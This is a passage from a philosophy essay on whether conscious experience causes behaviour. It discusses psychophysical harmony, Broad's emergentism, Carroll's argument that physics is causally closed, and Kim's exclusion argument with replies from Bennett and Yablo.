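Two hypothetical lineages contain the same number of animals, and their brains are identical down to the last neuron. In both, a burn causes a brain state B, which makes the animal pull away, and ripe fruit causes a brain state F, which makes it keep eating. In the matched lineage, B comes with pain and F with pleasure. In the swapped lineage, these feelings are reversed.

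Suppose that feelings do nothing. Of every 100 animals that touch a fire, 90 pull away in time and survive, and this number must be the same for both lineages because their brains and bodies are the same. If p is the matched lineage's share of the population, and w₁ and w₂ are the average numbers of surviving offspring in the matched and swapped lineages, the matched lineage's share in the next generation is

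p × w₁ / (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₂).

When w₁ equals w₂, this expression equals p, so each lineage remains half of the population, apart from chance fluctuations. The swapped animals feel pleasure when they recoil from fire and pain when they eat fruit, but they survive and reproduce as well as the others.

If pleasure makes animals continue what they are doing and pain makes them stop, the swapped animals linger in the fire, and perhaps only 10 in 100 survive. If survivors in both lineages have equally many offspring, the swapped lineage falls from half of the population to a tenth after one generation and about one in eighty after two. Selection then produces the match that James described.

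James's argument against inert feelings also applies to feelings that are redundant causes. If the neurons would have moved the animal in the same way without the pain, replacing the pain with pleasure would change nothing that selection could act on. A dualist who accepts closure therefore cannot avoid the argument by appealing to overdetermination.

### The by-product reply

An epiphenomenalist can object that the two lineages could not both exist in the same world. If fixed laws link brain states to feelings, animals in the same brain state have the same feelings. Selection favours the brain state that makes an animal pull away from fire, and pain accompanies that state.

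The philosopher Frank Jackson, who defended a form of epiphenomenalism in 1982, compared a feeling with no effects to the weight of a polar bear's coat. The coat's warmth helps the bear survive, while its weight slows the bear down. But a coat thick enough to be warm is also heavy, so selection for warmth produced weight as well. Similarly, the feeling could spread through a population by accompanying a useful brain state. This is a good answer to the argument that consciousness must be useful because it evolved.

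The by-product reply is a weaker answer to the argument from pleasure and pain, because it explains why animals have whatever feeling accompanies B but not why that feeling is pain. A thick coat is heavy because more hair has more mass, and nobody could change that without changing the rest of physics. If epiphenomenalism is true, however, the laws linking brains to feelings could have been different while every physical event stayed the same. Under some of those laws B would have been pleasant, and selection would have favoured it just as strongly.

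Jackson's epiphenomenalism concerned qualia, the properties that make an experience feel as it does. On this view, a pain can move a hand, provided that its painfulness plays no part. In *Mad Qualia*, Baysan argues that painfulness is epiphenomenal only if the laws of nature allow pains with entirely different causal powers. David Lewis imagined a man with such a pain, which made him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. Baysan's test is a problem for the by-product reply, because if the laws allow pain only in brain states that cause avoidance, every pain has the power to cause avoidance, and by his test painfulness isn't epiphenomenal. Dropping that label leaves most of the original problem in place, because a dualist who accepts closure must still say that the neurons' firing would have caused avoidance whatever it felt like.

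### Psychophysical harmony

Philosophers now call the fit between feelings and behaviour "psychophysical harmony". Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, traces the problem of explaining this fit to three assumptions: that experiences are distinct from physical states, that they provide reasons by their nature, and that the physical world is closed. Pain, for example, gives a person a reason to want it to stop. If closure holds and pain is distinct from the brain state that causes withdrawal, something has to explain why the withdrawal fits the reason that pain gives. Pautz imagines a "yuck-yum inversion" in which oranges taste like rotten flesh but people eat them eagerly and call them delicious. In another case, every brain state produces the same lukewarm feeling all over the body, but people still talk about colours and music.

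Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, accept the usual evolutionary account of why burns hurt but argue that it rests on the assumption that pain goes with avoidance. Selection can shape brains but not the laws that link brains to feelings. They also deny that a common cause in the brain is enough to explain the match between feeling and behavior. If a machine always made a crunching sound before printing "HIGH" and a soft buzz before printing "LOUD", a shared mechanism inside it would explain the pairings. If it instead made a high sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD", a shared mechanism would explain why each sound goes with some word, but not why the words fit the sounds.

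Cutter and Crummett take harmony as evidence for God, who would have reason to choose laws that let creatures respond sensibly to their experiences. They illustrate this with invented numbers. If atheism starts out ten times as probable as theism, and harmony is 50 times as likely under theism as under atheism, then theism ends up five times as probable as atheism (1/10 × 50 = 5). They accept that harmony may support other views equally well, such as the view that the universe tends towards value without a designer.

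The argument depends mostly on the figure of 50, which is hard to justify. Cutter and Crummett argue that most conceivable laws would produce disharmony, and that the simplest might pair every brain state with the same experience of a buzzing noise. But there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to such laws. Pautz, who has no solution of his own, asks why the amount of suffering in the world is not equally good evidence for a God who loves suffering. Even without the theological conclusion, a dualist who accepts closure has to explain the harmony or treat it as a brute fact.

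In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid also asks why the laws linking matter to experience apply to anything at all. They could have assigned experiences only to arrangements of matter that never occur, in which case nobody would feel anything.

### How an identity theorist escapes

The blogger Truth Teller (2023), in *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*, objects that the inverted cases assume that nothing stronger than a law of nature links brain states to feelings. Identity theorists reject this assumption. If pain is the brain state B, no animal can have B without pain, so the swapped lineage could not exist under any laws. Pain also has the effects that B has, so selection that favours B favours pain. James's first three steps can be true, but his conclusion does not apply, because feelings affect behaviour without violating closure. Functionalists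 can give a similar answer, since they define pain by its role in causing avoidance.

Saying that the link between brain states and feelings is necessary isn't enough. Pautz describes an "emergent" physicalism on which experiences are distinct from brain states but follow from them in every possible world. This view also makes the swapped lineage impossible, but it leaves unexplained why the necessary links pair bad feelings with avoidance in case after case. Identity theorists avoid this problem because they hold that an experience is a brain state, which leaves no pairing to explain.

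Identity theorists still have to say why B is bad for the animal that has it. Pautz suggests on their behalf that a bad sensation is, roughly, one that its owner is disposed to avoid, so it is no coincidence that animals avoid bad sensations. But pain is then no longer bad by its very nature, which Pautz finds unacceptable. Cutter and Crummett argue against similar views by imagining a mind without a body that has exactly the experience of someone under torture. It has no behaviour, but its experience still seems bad. Identity theorists can consistently reply that no such mind is possible, since the experience is a state of a brain, but they then give up the common belief that agony is bad simply because of how it feels.

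### A function without effects, or new physical laws

In a conference talk in July 2026, the philosopher Deborah Brown proposed that pain has a non-causal function, serving as a ground for decisions without causing them. Brown argues that pain cannot open the ion channels through which neurons fire, so neural activity must be the real cause of behaviour. On Brown's account, the function of pain is to mark certain neural pathways as salient. A decoding process in the brain then accumulates evidence of pain and triggers a decision when the evidence passes a threshold.

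The point about ion channels assumes that pain is something other than neural activity, which an identity theorist would deny. If pain is something else, Brown faces the same dilemma as Gibb. If the decoder would have responded differently without the mark, a physical process depended on the pain. If it would have responded the same way, a lineage in which pleasure marked those pathways would have survived equally well, so the match between pain and harm is again unexplained.

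James's solution was to let feelings act on the brain, and the physicist Adrian Kent has revived it. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (April 2026), he argued that consciousness is an epiphenomenon if every experience corresponds to brain events and standard physics fully governs those events. It is then hard to see why consciousness looks like a finely tuned survival mechanism. Kent thinks this problem, along with arguments for dualism and for the view that mind is widespread in nature, suggests that there are undiscovered physical laws associated with consciousness. He puts the probability of such laws at 0.2. He counts the success of present physics in describing living creatures as evidence against them, and it implies that any new effects must be very subtle. His reasoning also depends on rejecting the identity theory, which he does because he thinks we can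 consistently imagine a physically identical universe with different experiences or none.

New laws alone would not explain the match. Suppose pain attracted animals and pleasure repelled them. Selection would then favour animals that found food painful and fire pleasant, because they would approach the food and flee the fire. James took it for granted that pleasure attracts and pain repels, but an interactionist needs to explain why. One option, which Pautz mentions, is that behaviour responds to the reasons that feelings provide. Kent acknowledges that he is still struggling even to sketch a model in which consciousness has effects and its apparent fitness for survival makes sense.

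The subtlety of the effects is less of a problem for James's argument. Suppose apt feelings raised an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 90 per cent to 90.1 per cent. In a population large enough for luck to average out, a lineage with that advantage would outnumber a rival that began at the same size by about three to one after a thousand generations. So an influence too weak for physiologists to have noticed could still have determined which feelings go with which events.

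## The evidence that physics is closed, from Broad's emergentism to the Core Theory

Closure is an empirical claim, because neither logic nor the meaning of "physical" rules out an influence of experience on the brain. According to the philosopher Barry Loewer, it would count against closure if physicists had to posit fundamental mental properties to account for some clearly physical event. "Naturalism," an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, responds to critics who sometimes suggest that physicalists reject such properties out of loyalty to science, without an argument. It points out that scientists' views about what can produce physical effects have changed over the centuries. As late as the 1920s, a well-informed philosopher could think it an open question whether living things obey laws of their own.

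### Broad's emergentism

C. D. Broad pointed out in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925) that predicting what a whole will do requires knowing both how its parts behave separately and how those behaviours combine. The second does not follow from the first. For example, two taps that each deliver a known amount of water per minute may together deliver less than the sum if they share a pipe. For forces acting on bodies, physicists had found a simple rule of combination and checked it in many kinds of system. Someone who had never seen a clock could therefore use its design and the general laws of mechanics to work out how it runs.

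As far as anyone knew in 1925, chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only by examining silver chloride itself, not by studying silver, chlorine or their other compounds. Broad called a property "emergent" if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone or in other combinations. He thought the behaviour of living bodies might be emergent too.

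Broad's emergentism held that the same atoms, in a sufficiently complex arrangement, follow further laws and behave in ways that the laws for simpler arrangements do not imply. It did not add an ingredient to living things, as the biologist Hans Driesch had done when he proposed that an "entelechy" directs their matter. Broad objected that nobody had ever isolated an entelechy, or moved one from a living man into a corpse to see whether the corpse revived.

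Broad illustrated the difference with a "mathematical archangel" who can see atoms and perform any calculation. If chemistry is not emergent, the archangel can work out from the structure of atoms that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, and that ammonia dissolves readily in water. If chemistry is emergent, the archangel can learn these facts only by observing samples. The archangel could not predict what ammonia smells like in either case, and could at most calculate the changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves.

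Broad's archangel cannot predict the smell of ammonia, but this does not threaten closure. If the archangel can predict every nerve impulse, the physical account is complete, and the law that connects the impulses with the smell is like one of Chalmers's psychophysical laws. Emergent behaviour would threaten closure, because if brains obey extra laws of motion, the archangel will predict the wrong nerve impulses.

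Whether extra laws would make closure false depends on what "physical" means. If it means "fundamentally nonmental", an extra law for silver chloride is compatible with closure. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, also considers a stricter reading, on which "physical" means microscopic and closure implies that microscopic causes account for every microscopic effect. An extra law for silver chloride would violate closure on that stricter reading, while an extra law by which experience moved neurons would violate it on both readings.

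Broad saw no reason why new kinds of behaviour should not appear at certain levels of complexity, but he left it to people who knew the facts to decide whether emergentism was true. His chemical example soon became less convincing. In 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate the bond between two hydrogen atoms from the electrical forces among their electrons and nuclei. Silver chloride was far harder to calculate, but chemists no longer had much reason to think that it obeyed a law of its own.

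### The decline of vital and mental forces

Papineau's history of closure starts earlier, with Leibniz, whose physics implied closure because in it bodies change speed only when they collide. Newton's later physics did not imply closure, because it allowed forces that act without contact, such as gravity, and set no limit on how many kinds there were. Newton's followers came to recognise magnetic and chemical forces, forces of adhesion, and also vital and mental forces that arose only in living or sentient bodies, so they could accept a mental force that moved matter in the brain as one force among many.

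The conservation of energy restricted the kinds of force that could exist. A force that slows a body down has to store the lost energy and be able to return it, so it cannot act arbitrarily. Papineau notes that this troubled many Victorian thinkers, who had hoped that mental forces might arise spontaneously. But the law still allowed mental forces with energy of their own.

Helmholtz's argument against a life force has the same limit. As Driesch retold it, a life force that could suspend gravity would let someone lift a weight without using energy, restore gravity and extract energy from the fall. A one-kilogram weight raised ten metres would yield about 98 joules each time, and the cycle could be repeated indefinitely. The argument rules out a life force that suspends gravity without using energy, but not one that supplies the 98 joules from stored energy.

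Papineau therefore gives most of the credit to physiology and molecular biology. From the late nineteenth century onwards, researchers learned much about how nerves, brains and eventually the insides of cells work, and they found no sign of anything beyond basic physical forces. Physicists had meanwhile traced magnetism, adhesion and chemical bonding to electromagnetism, leaving a very short list of basic forces. Papineau thinks that the evidence became overwhelming only in the mid-twentieth century, and that this is why physicalism became popular among philosophers then. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, a post on a philosophy blog, points out that parts of this history are openly speculative. Even if Papineau is wrong about why physicalism became popular, the evidence from physiology is unaffected.

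The evidence that physics is closed is mainly the failure to find irreducibly mental causes. Montero and Papineau argue that long investigation of bodily movement has found none, so they probably don't exist. Physiologists haven't identified every cause of every bodily movement, and Montero and Papineau don't claim otherwise. They consider the objection that the methods used might be unable to detect mental causes, just as someone who visits a cellar only by day has little reason to conclude that it has no bats. They reply that no other method of investigation has found irreducibly mental causes either.

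The more likely physiologists were to find mental forces if they existed, the stronger the evidence their failure provides. Suppose the probability of mental forces is initially 50 per cent. If physiologists had a 90 per cent chance of finding such forces by now, their failure lowers that probability to about 9 per cent. If they had only a 10 per cent chance, it falls to about 47 per cent. Physiologists would very likely have found forces strong enough to drive a muscle directly. They may have had little chance of finding an influence that only occasionally affects whether a few neurons fire, so physiology alone gives little reason to reject it.

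### Carroll's argument from the Core Theory

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* that physicists already know how the particles that make up a brain behave in every situation that arises in a human body. The Core Theory, which describes these particles, combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, and there may be deeper laws beneath it, but Carroll claims that none of this makes a difference to neurons.

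A theory's success in one domain does not usually guarantee its success in another. Newton's theory of gravity is accurate enough to guide a rocket to the Moon, but it fails for the gravitational waves from black holes that orbit each other, and nothing in Newton's equations shows where the theory stops working. In a companion paper, *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), Carroll argues that the Core Theory is different because it is an effective quantum field theory. In a quantum field theory, particles such as electrons are excitations of fields that fill all of space. "Effective" means that the theory applies only up to a certain energy, called the cut-off (Λ).

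The cut-off, Λ, lets us trust the theory at low energies without knowing what happens above it. Unknown heavy particles, or some unknown fine structure of space, would affect low-energy processes in two ways. They would shift quantities such as masses and charges, but experimenters' measurements of those quantities already include the shift. They would also add corrections that shrink as a power of E/Λ, where E is the energy that particles exchange when they interact, so the corrections are negligible at energies far below the cut-off.

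Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory for energy exchanges up to about 10¹¹ electron volts, where one electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. The chemical reactions in a living body involve less than 10² electron volts. The ratio of these energies, E/Λ, is therefore below 10² / 10¹¹ = 10⁻⁹. A correction proportional to this ratio would be on the order of parts per billion, and one proportional to its square would be a billion times smaller. For the theory to fail in a neuron because of its energy limit, physicists would have to be wrong about that limit by a factor of over a billion. The theory also requires gravity to be weak, as it is everywhere in the Solar System.

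Unknown particles might also be light enough to take part in low-energy processes. Carroll answers that, because of symmetries of quantum field theory, any new particle that can exert a force on an electron can also be produced by colliding electrons with their antiparticles, positrons. Colliders would have revealed such a particle unless it interacts too weakly with ordinary matter to affect a neuron. Searches for new long-range forces between ordinary objects have also ruled out any strong enough to matter.

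Carroll argues that we can draw conclusions about a brain from experiments that collide a few particles at a time, even though a brain contains roughly 10²⁷ particles, because by the standards of particle physics it is almost empty. His unit of length is the electron's Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, which is a natural scale for an electron in quantum theory. A brain of 1,260 cubic centimetres contains about 10³² cubes of that size, so there is fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

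His other reply is that interactions in the Core Theory are local. A field at one point responds only to the values of fields at that point and how they are changing there. An electron therefore obeys the same equations in a rock as in a brain, and the rest of the brain can affect it only through the fields where it is. Carroll contrasts electrons with bacteria, some of which switch genes on or off according to how many other bacteria are nearby. Bacteria can do this because they have internal machinery that measures their surroundings, whereas electrons have no internal structure.

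### Carroll's dilemma

The part of the Core Theory that matters for biology covers electrons, atomic nuclei and electromagnetic fields, and its central equation fits on one line. Given the quantum state of a brain, the equation determines how that state evolves until something amounting to a measurement happens. Carroll concludes that any approach to consciousness "will either modify this equation, or it won't".

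He sketches how a modification might look. The equation contains a mass mₙ and a charge qₙ for each type of particle n, and these could depend on the situation S in which the particle finds itself:

mₙ → mₙ(S), qₙ → qₙ(S).

If S included experiences, a feeling could change the rates of chemical reactions in the brain and so change what a person does. Carroll asks where the energy would come from. An electron's mass is equivalent to about 511,000 electron volts. If a feeling raised that mass by one per cent, each electron would gain about 5,110 electron volts, more than fifty times Carroll's upper limit for a reaction in the body. Even a change of one part in a million would be about half an electron volt, enough to matter in chemistry. A theorist who proposed such changes would have to say whether the energy comes from some mental store or whether energy is not conserved.

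The other modification concerns chance. When someone measures a quantum system, the theory assigns each possible outcome a a number ψₐ, the amplitude, and the Born rule gives the probability of that outcome as p(a) = |ψₐ|². Carroll considers replacing this with

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ),

where Mₐ is some mental aspect of the situation. An amplitude of 0.6 normally means a probability of 36 per cent. Suppose that a feeling raised it to 40 per cent, and that the outcome determined whether a certain molecule in a neuron reacted. The laboratory instruments that confirmed the Born rule have no feelings, so they would have shown nothing unusual. To tell 40 from 36 per cent with reasonable confidence, an experimenter would need about 1,300 repetitions of the same event in the same mental state. This modification violates the chance form of closure.

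Carroll accepts that existing data do not rule out either change. But he demands that anyone who proposes one be as exact as a physicist would have to be, and say what S or M is, how it changes over time and what form the new rule takes. The demand is fair, although a vague proposal could still be true.

Carroll recommends leaving the equation alone instead. He regards experience as "weakly emergent", meaning that talk of experiences is a less detailed but accurate way of describing processes that physics also describes. Someone who hears that a woman was conscious of being watched can predict some of what she will do next, so experience has a causal role at that level of description. But a dualist who leaves the equation alone has to accept that the extra mental ingredient has no influence on what anyone does, and Carroll thinks no convincing account of consciousness could give such an ingredient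 a central role.

An apparent middle course is that a physical state P always produces a mental state M, and M produces the behaviour B. Carroll replies that P then always leads to B, so an account of physical behaviour could leave M out. But the resulting law from P to B may differ from the Core Theory. If the organisation of a whole brain determined M, and M changed the motion of electrons, that motion would depart from the Core Theory even if we described it without mentioning M. Such a law would be emergent in Broad's sense, and it belongs with the proposals that modify the equation.

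### From colliders to brains

Carroll's argument is strongest against unknown particles and forces that behave like the known ones, and weaker against Broad's kind of law. The factor of a billion measures a distance in energy, but an emergentist expects the Core Theory to fail at some level of organisation rather than at some energy, and no collider has tested that. Carroll grants that present data do not necessarily exclude laws that take effect only in complex arrangements of particles.

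The brain is distinctive in how its parts are connected. Its low density does not help much here, since water is about as dense and nobody proposes that water is conscious because of how closely its particles are packed.

Locality is a better reason to doubt emergent laws. If an electron's mass depended on how complex the surrounding brain was, what happened at one point would depend directly on a pattern spread over several centimetres. No interaction in the Core Theory works like that. An emergentist could suppose that a new field carries the information to the electron, but colliders would have detected a field that acts on electrons, unless that field also obeys special laws in brains.

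But the evidence for locality also comes from outside conscious brains. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll lists non-local forces in brains among the loopholes, along with unusual behaviour in the collapse of quantum states. He acknowledges that the argument assumes physicalism. An interactionist can therefore reply, as Pitts did about conservation laws, that collider experiments show only how electrons move when no mind acts on them.

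The step from colliders to brains is therefore an induction. By Broad's standard, it is reasonable to extend a rule of combination to a new system once people have verified it in systems "of very different composition, complexity, and internal structure". In 1925 only mechanics met this standard. Since then scientists have successfully applied the same quantum laws to atoms, molecules, crystals and the chemistry of living cells, and the domains that once seemed to need their own laws have turned out not to. Conscious brains could still be an exception, but physics gives no reason to expect one.

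*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (Adlam 2024) questions whether quantum field theory supports most physicists' assumption that what happens on small scales fixes what happens on large ones. Physicists use a mathematical procedure called the renormalisation group to move from a description at one scale to a description at another. Adlam argues that this procedure can be run backwards except at certain special points, so the relation between small and large is fairly symmetric. It then becomes at least technically possible that the large does not supervene on the small. This weakens the claim that particles are more basic than brains, but it does not by itself change any prediction about how an electron in a brain will move. A theorist who wants experience to change such predictions still has to supply a new law.

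### Whether physics contains causes

All this evidence concerns laws and states, while closure is usually a thesis about causes. In 1913 Bertrand Russell called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survives, "like the monarchy", because people wrongly think it harmless. Some philosophers now hold the milder view that causes are real but do not appear in fundamental physics. Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* sets out two of their reasons.

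Causes normally come before their effects, but basic equations such as Newton's second law work equally well in both directions of time. An astronomer can calculate where the planets were last year in the same way as where they will be next year. People also single out particular events as causes, such as the striking of a match, whereas the laws relate the complete state of one region to the state of another. To determine the button press in the experiment, one would need the state of everything within 30,000 kilometres a tenth of a second earlier, because light can travel that far in that time. In Tiehen's example, as far as fundamental physics is concerned, Oswald's shot is no more a cause of Kennedy's death in 1963 than the publication of a philosophy paper in 1951 is.

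The philosopher Andrew Melnyk defends closure by generalising from cases in which physical effects have turned out to have sufficient physical causes. Tiehen objects that if fundamental physics contains no causes, it supplies no such cases, and the induction loses much of its evidence. The induction would then have to rely on sciences such as thermodynamics and chemistry.

*Causal Stance* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) makes the related argument that Kim equated closure with physical determinism, the thesis that physical states and laws fix later physical states. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept determinism but hold that closure has no meaning in the language of physics, because that language does not distinguish causes from effects. Newton's f = ma is symmetrical, but an engineer changes the force to change the acceleration and can seldom do the reverse. They show this direction by writing a :=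 f/m, in a notation from causal inference.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi then describe a deterministic system in which closure is false. Its upper level sets an equation as a goal, and a feedback mechanism adjusts the states of the lower level until they satisfy it. If changes in the upper level count as mental, mental events cause physical ones. A thermostat is similar, in that turning the dial warms the room but the room's temperature has no effect on the dial. They say that their upper level involves only physical things, so closure fails here only because of how they divide "mental" from "physical", and this failure would not give a non-physical experience any influence.

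The simplest response to these objections is to state closure without the word "cause", much as Montero and Papineau do. In this version, earlier physical states and laws fix each physical event or its chances. It is supported by the evidence that Tiehen thought was lost, because every successful calculation of an orbit or an atomic spectrum shows physical states fixing later ones. It does not matter that later states also fix earlier ones. Theories of consciousness remain as constrained as before, because they still cannot include neural activity that physical states and laws do not lead to.

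The restated thesis does not imply that everything non-physical lacks physical effects. Tiehen imagines a world in which a cue ball knocks the eight-ball towards a pocket. A non-physical substance, ectoplasm, is about to stop the eight-ball, but a second one, "prevectoplasm", always stops the ectoplasm first. Physical events and laws are the same as in the actual world. Yet the eight-ball would not have reached the pocket without the prevectoplasm, so if a cause is whatever makes a difference, something non-physical helped to cause a physical event. Philosophers who think that causes must pass on energy or a similar quantity will deny this. An argument from the restated thesis to a conclusion about what experiences cause therefore needs a further premise about causation. The philosopher Alyssa Ney prefers to avoid the problem by keeping causes in fundamental physics.

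The restated thesis also has to specify which laws it covers. Broad believed that the properties of silver chloride were "completely determined" by those of silver and chlorine, together with their arrangement. An emergentist could likewise hold that a brain's physical state fixes what the brain does next, under a law that applies only to conscious brains. If that law counts as physical, the restated thesis is true even though electrons in a conscious brain depart from the Core Theory. To exclude this case, the thesis must include the claim that the laws at work in brains are the same as those in rocks and test tubes. Physiologists' findings and Carroll's argument support that stronger claim, though not conclusively.

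## The argument from closure to physicalism, and the replies to it

Even if physics is closed inside brains, it doesn't follow that experience is physical, because an epiphenomenalist can accept closure too. Physicalists reach their conclusion by adding that experiences have physical effects and that these effects don't regularly have two separate causes.

David Lewis gave an early version of the argument in 1966. As Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, recounts, Lewis held that people pick out mental states by their causal roles and that physical states play those roles. He concluded that the mental states are those physical states, and he made closure an explicit premise under the name "the explanatory adequacy of physics". Lewis thought it part of the concept of pain that pain has certain effects. Later writers treat this as an ordinary fact about the world,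 as Papineau did in the version that Menzies (2015), in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, sets out. Applied to experience, it runs:

1. Experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences are not systematically overdetermined.
4. Therefore, experiences are physical.

In the button experiment, the subject's experience of red causes her to press. Closure implies that something physical, such as a pattern of activity in her cortex, is enough to cause the press. If the experience were something other than this physical cause, the press would have two sufficient causes, like the death of a prisoner hit by two fatal shots at the same moment. That happens occasionally, but it would have to happen every time anyone acted on an experience. So the experience is the brain activity,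 or part of it. As Menzies notes, the argument covers only mental events that have physical effects. It would not apply to a faint itch that changed nothing in a person's brain or behaviour.

People who reject the conclusion disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Epiphenomenalists deny that the experience caused the press. Norman Malcolm, usually credited with the modern form of the problem, used it in 1968 to argue that reasons could not cause actions. Interactionists in Descartes's tradition deny closure. A few dualists, such as Eugene Mills, accept that the press is overdetermined. Identity theorists accept the premises and the conclusion. Many other physicalists accept closure and agree that experiences have effects, but don't want to identify experiences with brain states. Jaegwon Kim directed his version of the argument at them.

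### Kim's exclusion argument

Most physicalists have not been identity theorists since 1967, when Hilary Putnam argued that mental states are multiply realisable. An octopus could be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from a human's, so pain doesn't seem to be any particular kind of neural activity. Non-reductive physicalists conclude that mental properties are distinct from physical properties but depend on them. In humans, a certain neural property "realises" pain, and nothing could have that property without being in pain.

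Kim argued from 1989 onwards that this position is unstable. Let M be the subject's experience of red and P the neural property that realises it. His argument, most fully developed in books of 1998 and 2005, goes as follows:

1. M is distinct from P and from every other physical property.
2. M causes the press.
3. By closure, the press also has a sufficient physical cause at the time of M. The obvious candidate is P.
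4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.
5. The press is not a genuine case of overdetermination.

These claims can't all be true. Kim thought the fourth, which he called the exclusion principle, was almost true by definition, and he was unwilling to give up closure. Anyone who keeps M distinct from P therefore has to accept that P does all the causing. Kim took this as a reason to identify mental properties with physical ones wherever possible.

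A non-reductive physicalist might retreat to the claim that experiences at least cause other mental states. Suppose that seeing the red lamp makes the subject think of a stop sign. Call this thought M* and the neural property that realises it P*. Kim's "supervenience argument" blocks the retreat:

1. Suppose that M causes M*.
2. M* supervenes on P*, so once P* occurs, M* must occur, whatever happened earlier.
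3. M can therefore bring about M* only by bringing about P*.
4. P* is physical, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably P.
5. By the exclusion principle, and since P* is not overdetermined, P causes P* and M does not.
6. So M causes neither P* nor M*.

Non-reductive physicalists rely on supervenience to make their view a form of physicalism. Kim argues that supervenience prevents mental states from influencing even one another.

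The same reasoning seems to apply to any property that depends on lower-level ones. Gibb's survey *Recent Work on Mental Causation* describes Ned Block's worry about "causal drainage", that chemical causes would replace biological ones and physical causes would replace chemical ones, until only fundamental physics caused anything. Some philosophers take this as proof that the argument contains a mistake, since hearts clearly do pump blood. Others reply that the question is how such properties can have effects, not whether they do, and that Kim's opponents still have to answer it.

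Kim's own answer, in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), kept a causal role for some mental states but not for others. He thought beliefs and desires could be defined by their causal roles. The subject's belief that the lamp is red is whatever state the lamp produces in her that, together with her wish to follow instructions, leads her to press. Neuroscientists can look for that state, and the belief has the same effects as the state they find. But Kim did not think the way red looks could be defined by what it does, because he found it conceivable that the same role could go with a different look, or with none.

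Kim allowed that differences between experiences could be defined functionally. A driver has to be able to tell red from green, but she could drive just as well if the way each color looks to her were swapped. The felt quality itself can't be defined this way, and Kim accepted that it has no physical effects. So Kim, the philosopher best known for arguing from closure to physicalism, became an epiphenomenalist about felt quality, which is what theories of consciousness try to explain.

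### Identity and the octopus

If M is identical to P, there is no second cause for the exclusion argument to rule out. The identity is compatible with every version of closure, including strong closure, and the subject's experience causes the press as fully as anything in her brain does.

The main obstacle to identifying pain with one kind of neural activity is that octopuses, whose nervous systems differ greatly from ours, may feel pain too. Kim and Lewis replied that "pain" may name several properties, as "jade" names two minerals. Pain would then be one kind of neural activity in humans and another in octopuses. The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that the two animals would share no single natural kind when they are in pain. This is easier to accept for beliefs than for experiences. If an octopus's pain and a human's hurt in exactly the same way, they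 seem to share at least the property of hurting that way.

John Heil and David Robb avoid this result by distinguishing two senses of "property". In one sense, a property is a feature of a particular object, such as the redness of this lamp, which no other lamp has. In the other, it is a type to which many such features belong. They hold that one particular feature of the subject's brain causes the press and belongs to both a mental and a physical type. Pain can then be a single type with examples in humans and octopuses. Their critics ask whether the feature causes the press because it belongs to the mental type or only because it belongs to the physical one, which repeats Kim's question. Heil and Robb could answer that the particular feature does the causing and the types only classify it, but a critic who wanted the hurtfulness of pain to matter may not be satisfied.

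### Bennett's test for overdetermination

Other physicalists keep M and P distinct and reject the exclusion principle. They grant that the press has two sufficient causes but deny that it resembles a death by firing squad, because the two bullets are independent and M and P are not. The philosopher Karen Bennett made this precise with a test that Kroedel (2020), in *The Exclusion Problem*, also uses. For the press to be overdetermined, two statements must be true:

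- If P had occurred without M, the subject would still have pressed.
- If M had occurred without P, the subject would still have pressed.

The corresponding statements are true of the firing squad, since either bullet would have killed the prisoner without the other. Bennett also requires that the statements not be true merely because they suppose something impossible. Philosophers often treat "if a square had been round, pigs would have flown" as true, but only in an empty sense. According to a non-reductive physicalist, P could not have occurred without M, so the statement about P without M is at best true in this empty sense. On this view, the press fails the test and is not overdetermined.

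A dualist can't give the same answer, because she thinks P could have occurred without M in a world with different laws linking brains to experiences. If closure holds, the neurons in that world would still have moved the finger. Bennett's test therefore protects distinct mental causes only for people who think P could not have occurred without M under any laws.

Menzies finds the result unsatisfying even for physicalists. If P had been missing and some other neural activity had realised M, the subject would still have pressed, so P begins to look like the superfluous cause. Physicalists also have to explain why the tie between M and P is so strong. Sydney Shoemaker proposed that the causal powers of a mental property are some of the powers of its realiser. P has the power to move the finger and the power to produce a certain trace on an electrode, while M has only the first. On this account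 M and P do not compete as causes, just as a man who treads on someone's toe does not compete with his own foot. Heil objects that philosophers who reason like this may be mistaking a less detailed description of the brain for a further property of it.

This reply is compatible with weak closure. It is also compatible with strong closure if "physical" means "fundamentally nonmental", because M consists only in physical goings-on. But if only the properties that physicists and neuroscientists mention count as physical, the reply implies that strong closure is false.

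### Yablo's pigeon

In 1992 Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) contrasts two explanations, that the target's being red caused the peck and that its being scarlet did. Being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. Yablo said that the target's redness is "proportional" to the peck, while its being scarlet is too specific. He thought the explanation that mentions red was at least the better one, and in this case the only true one.

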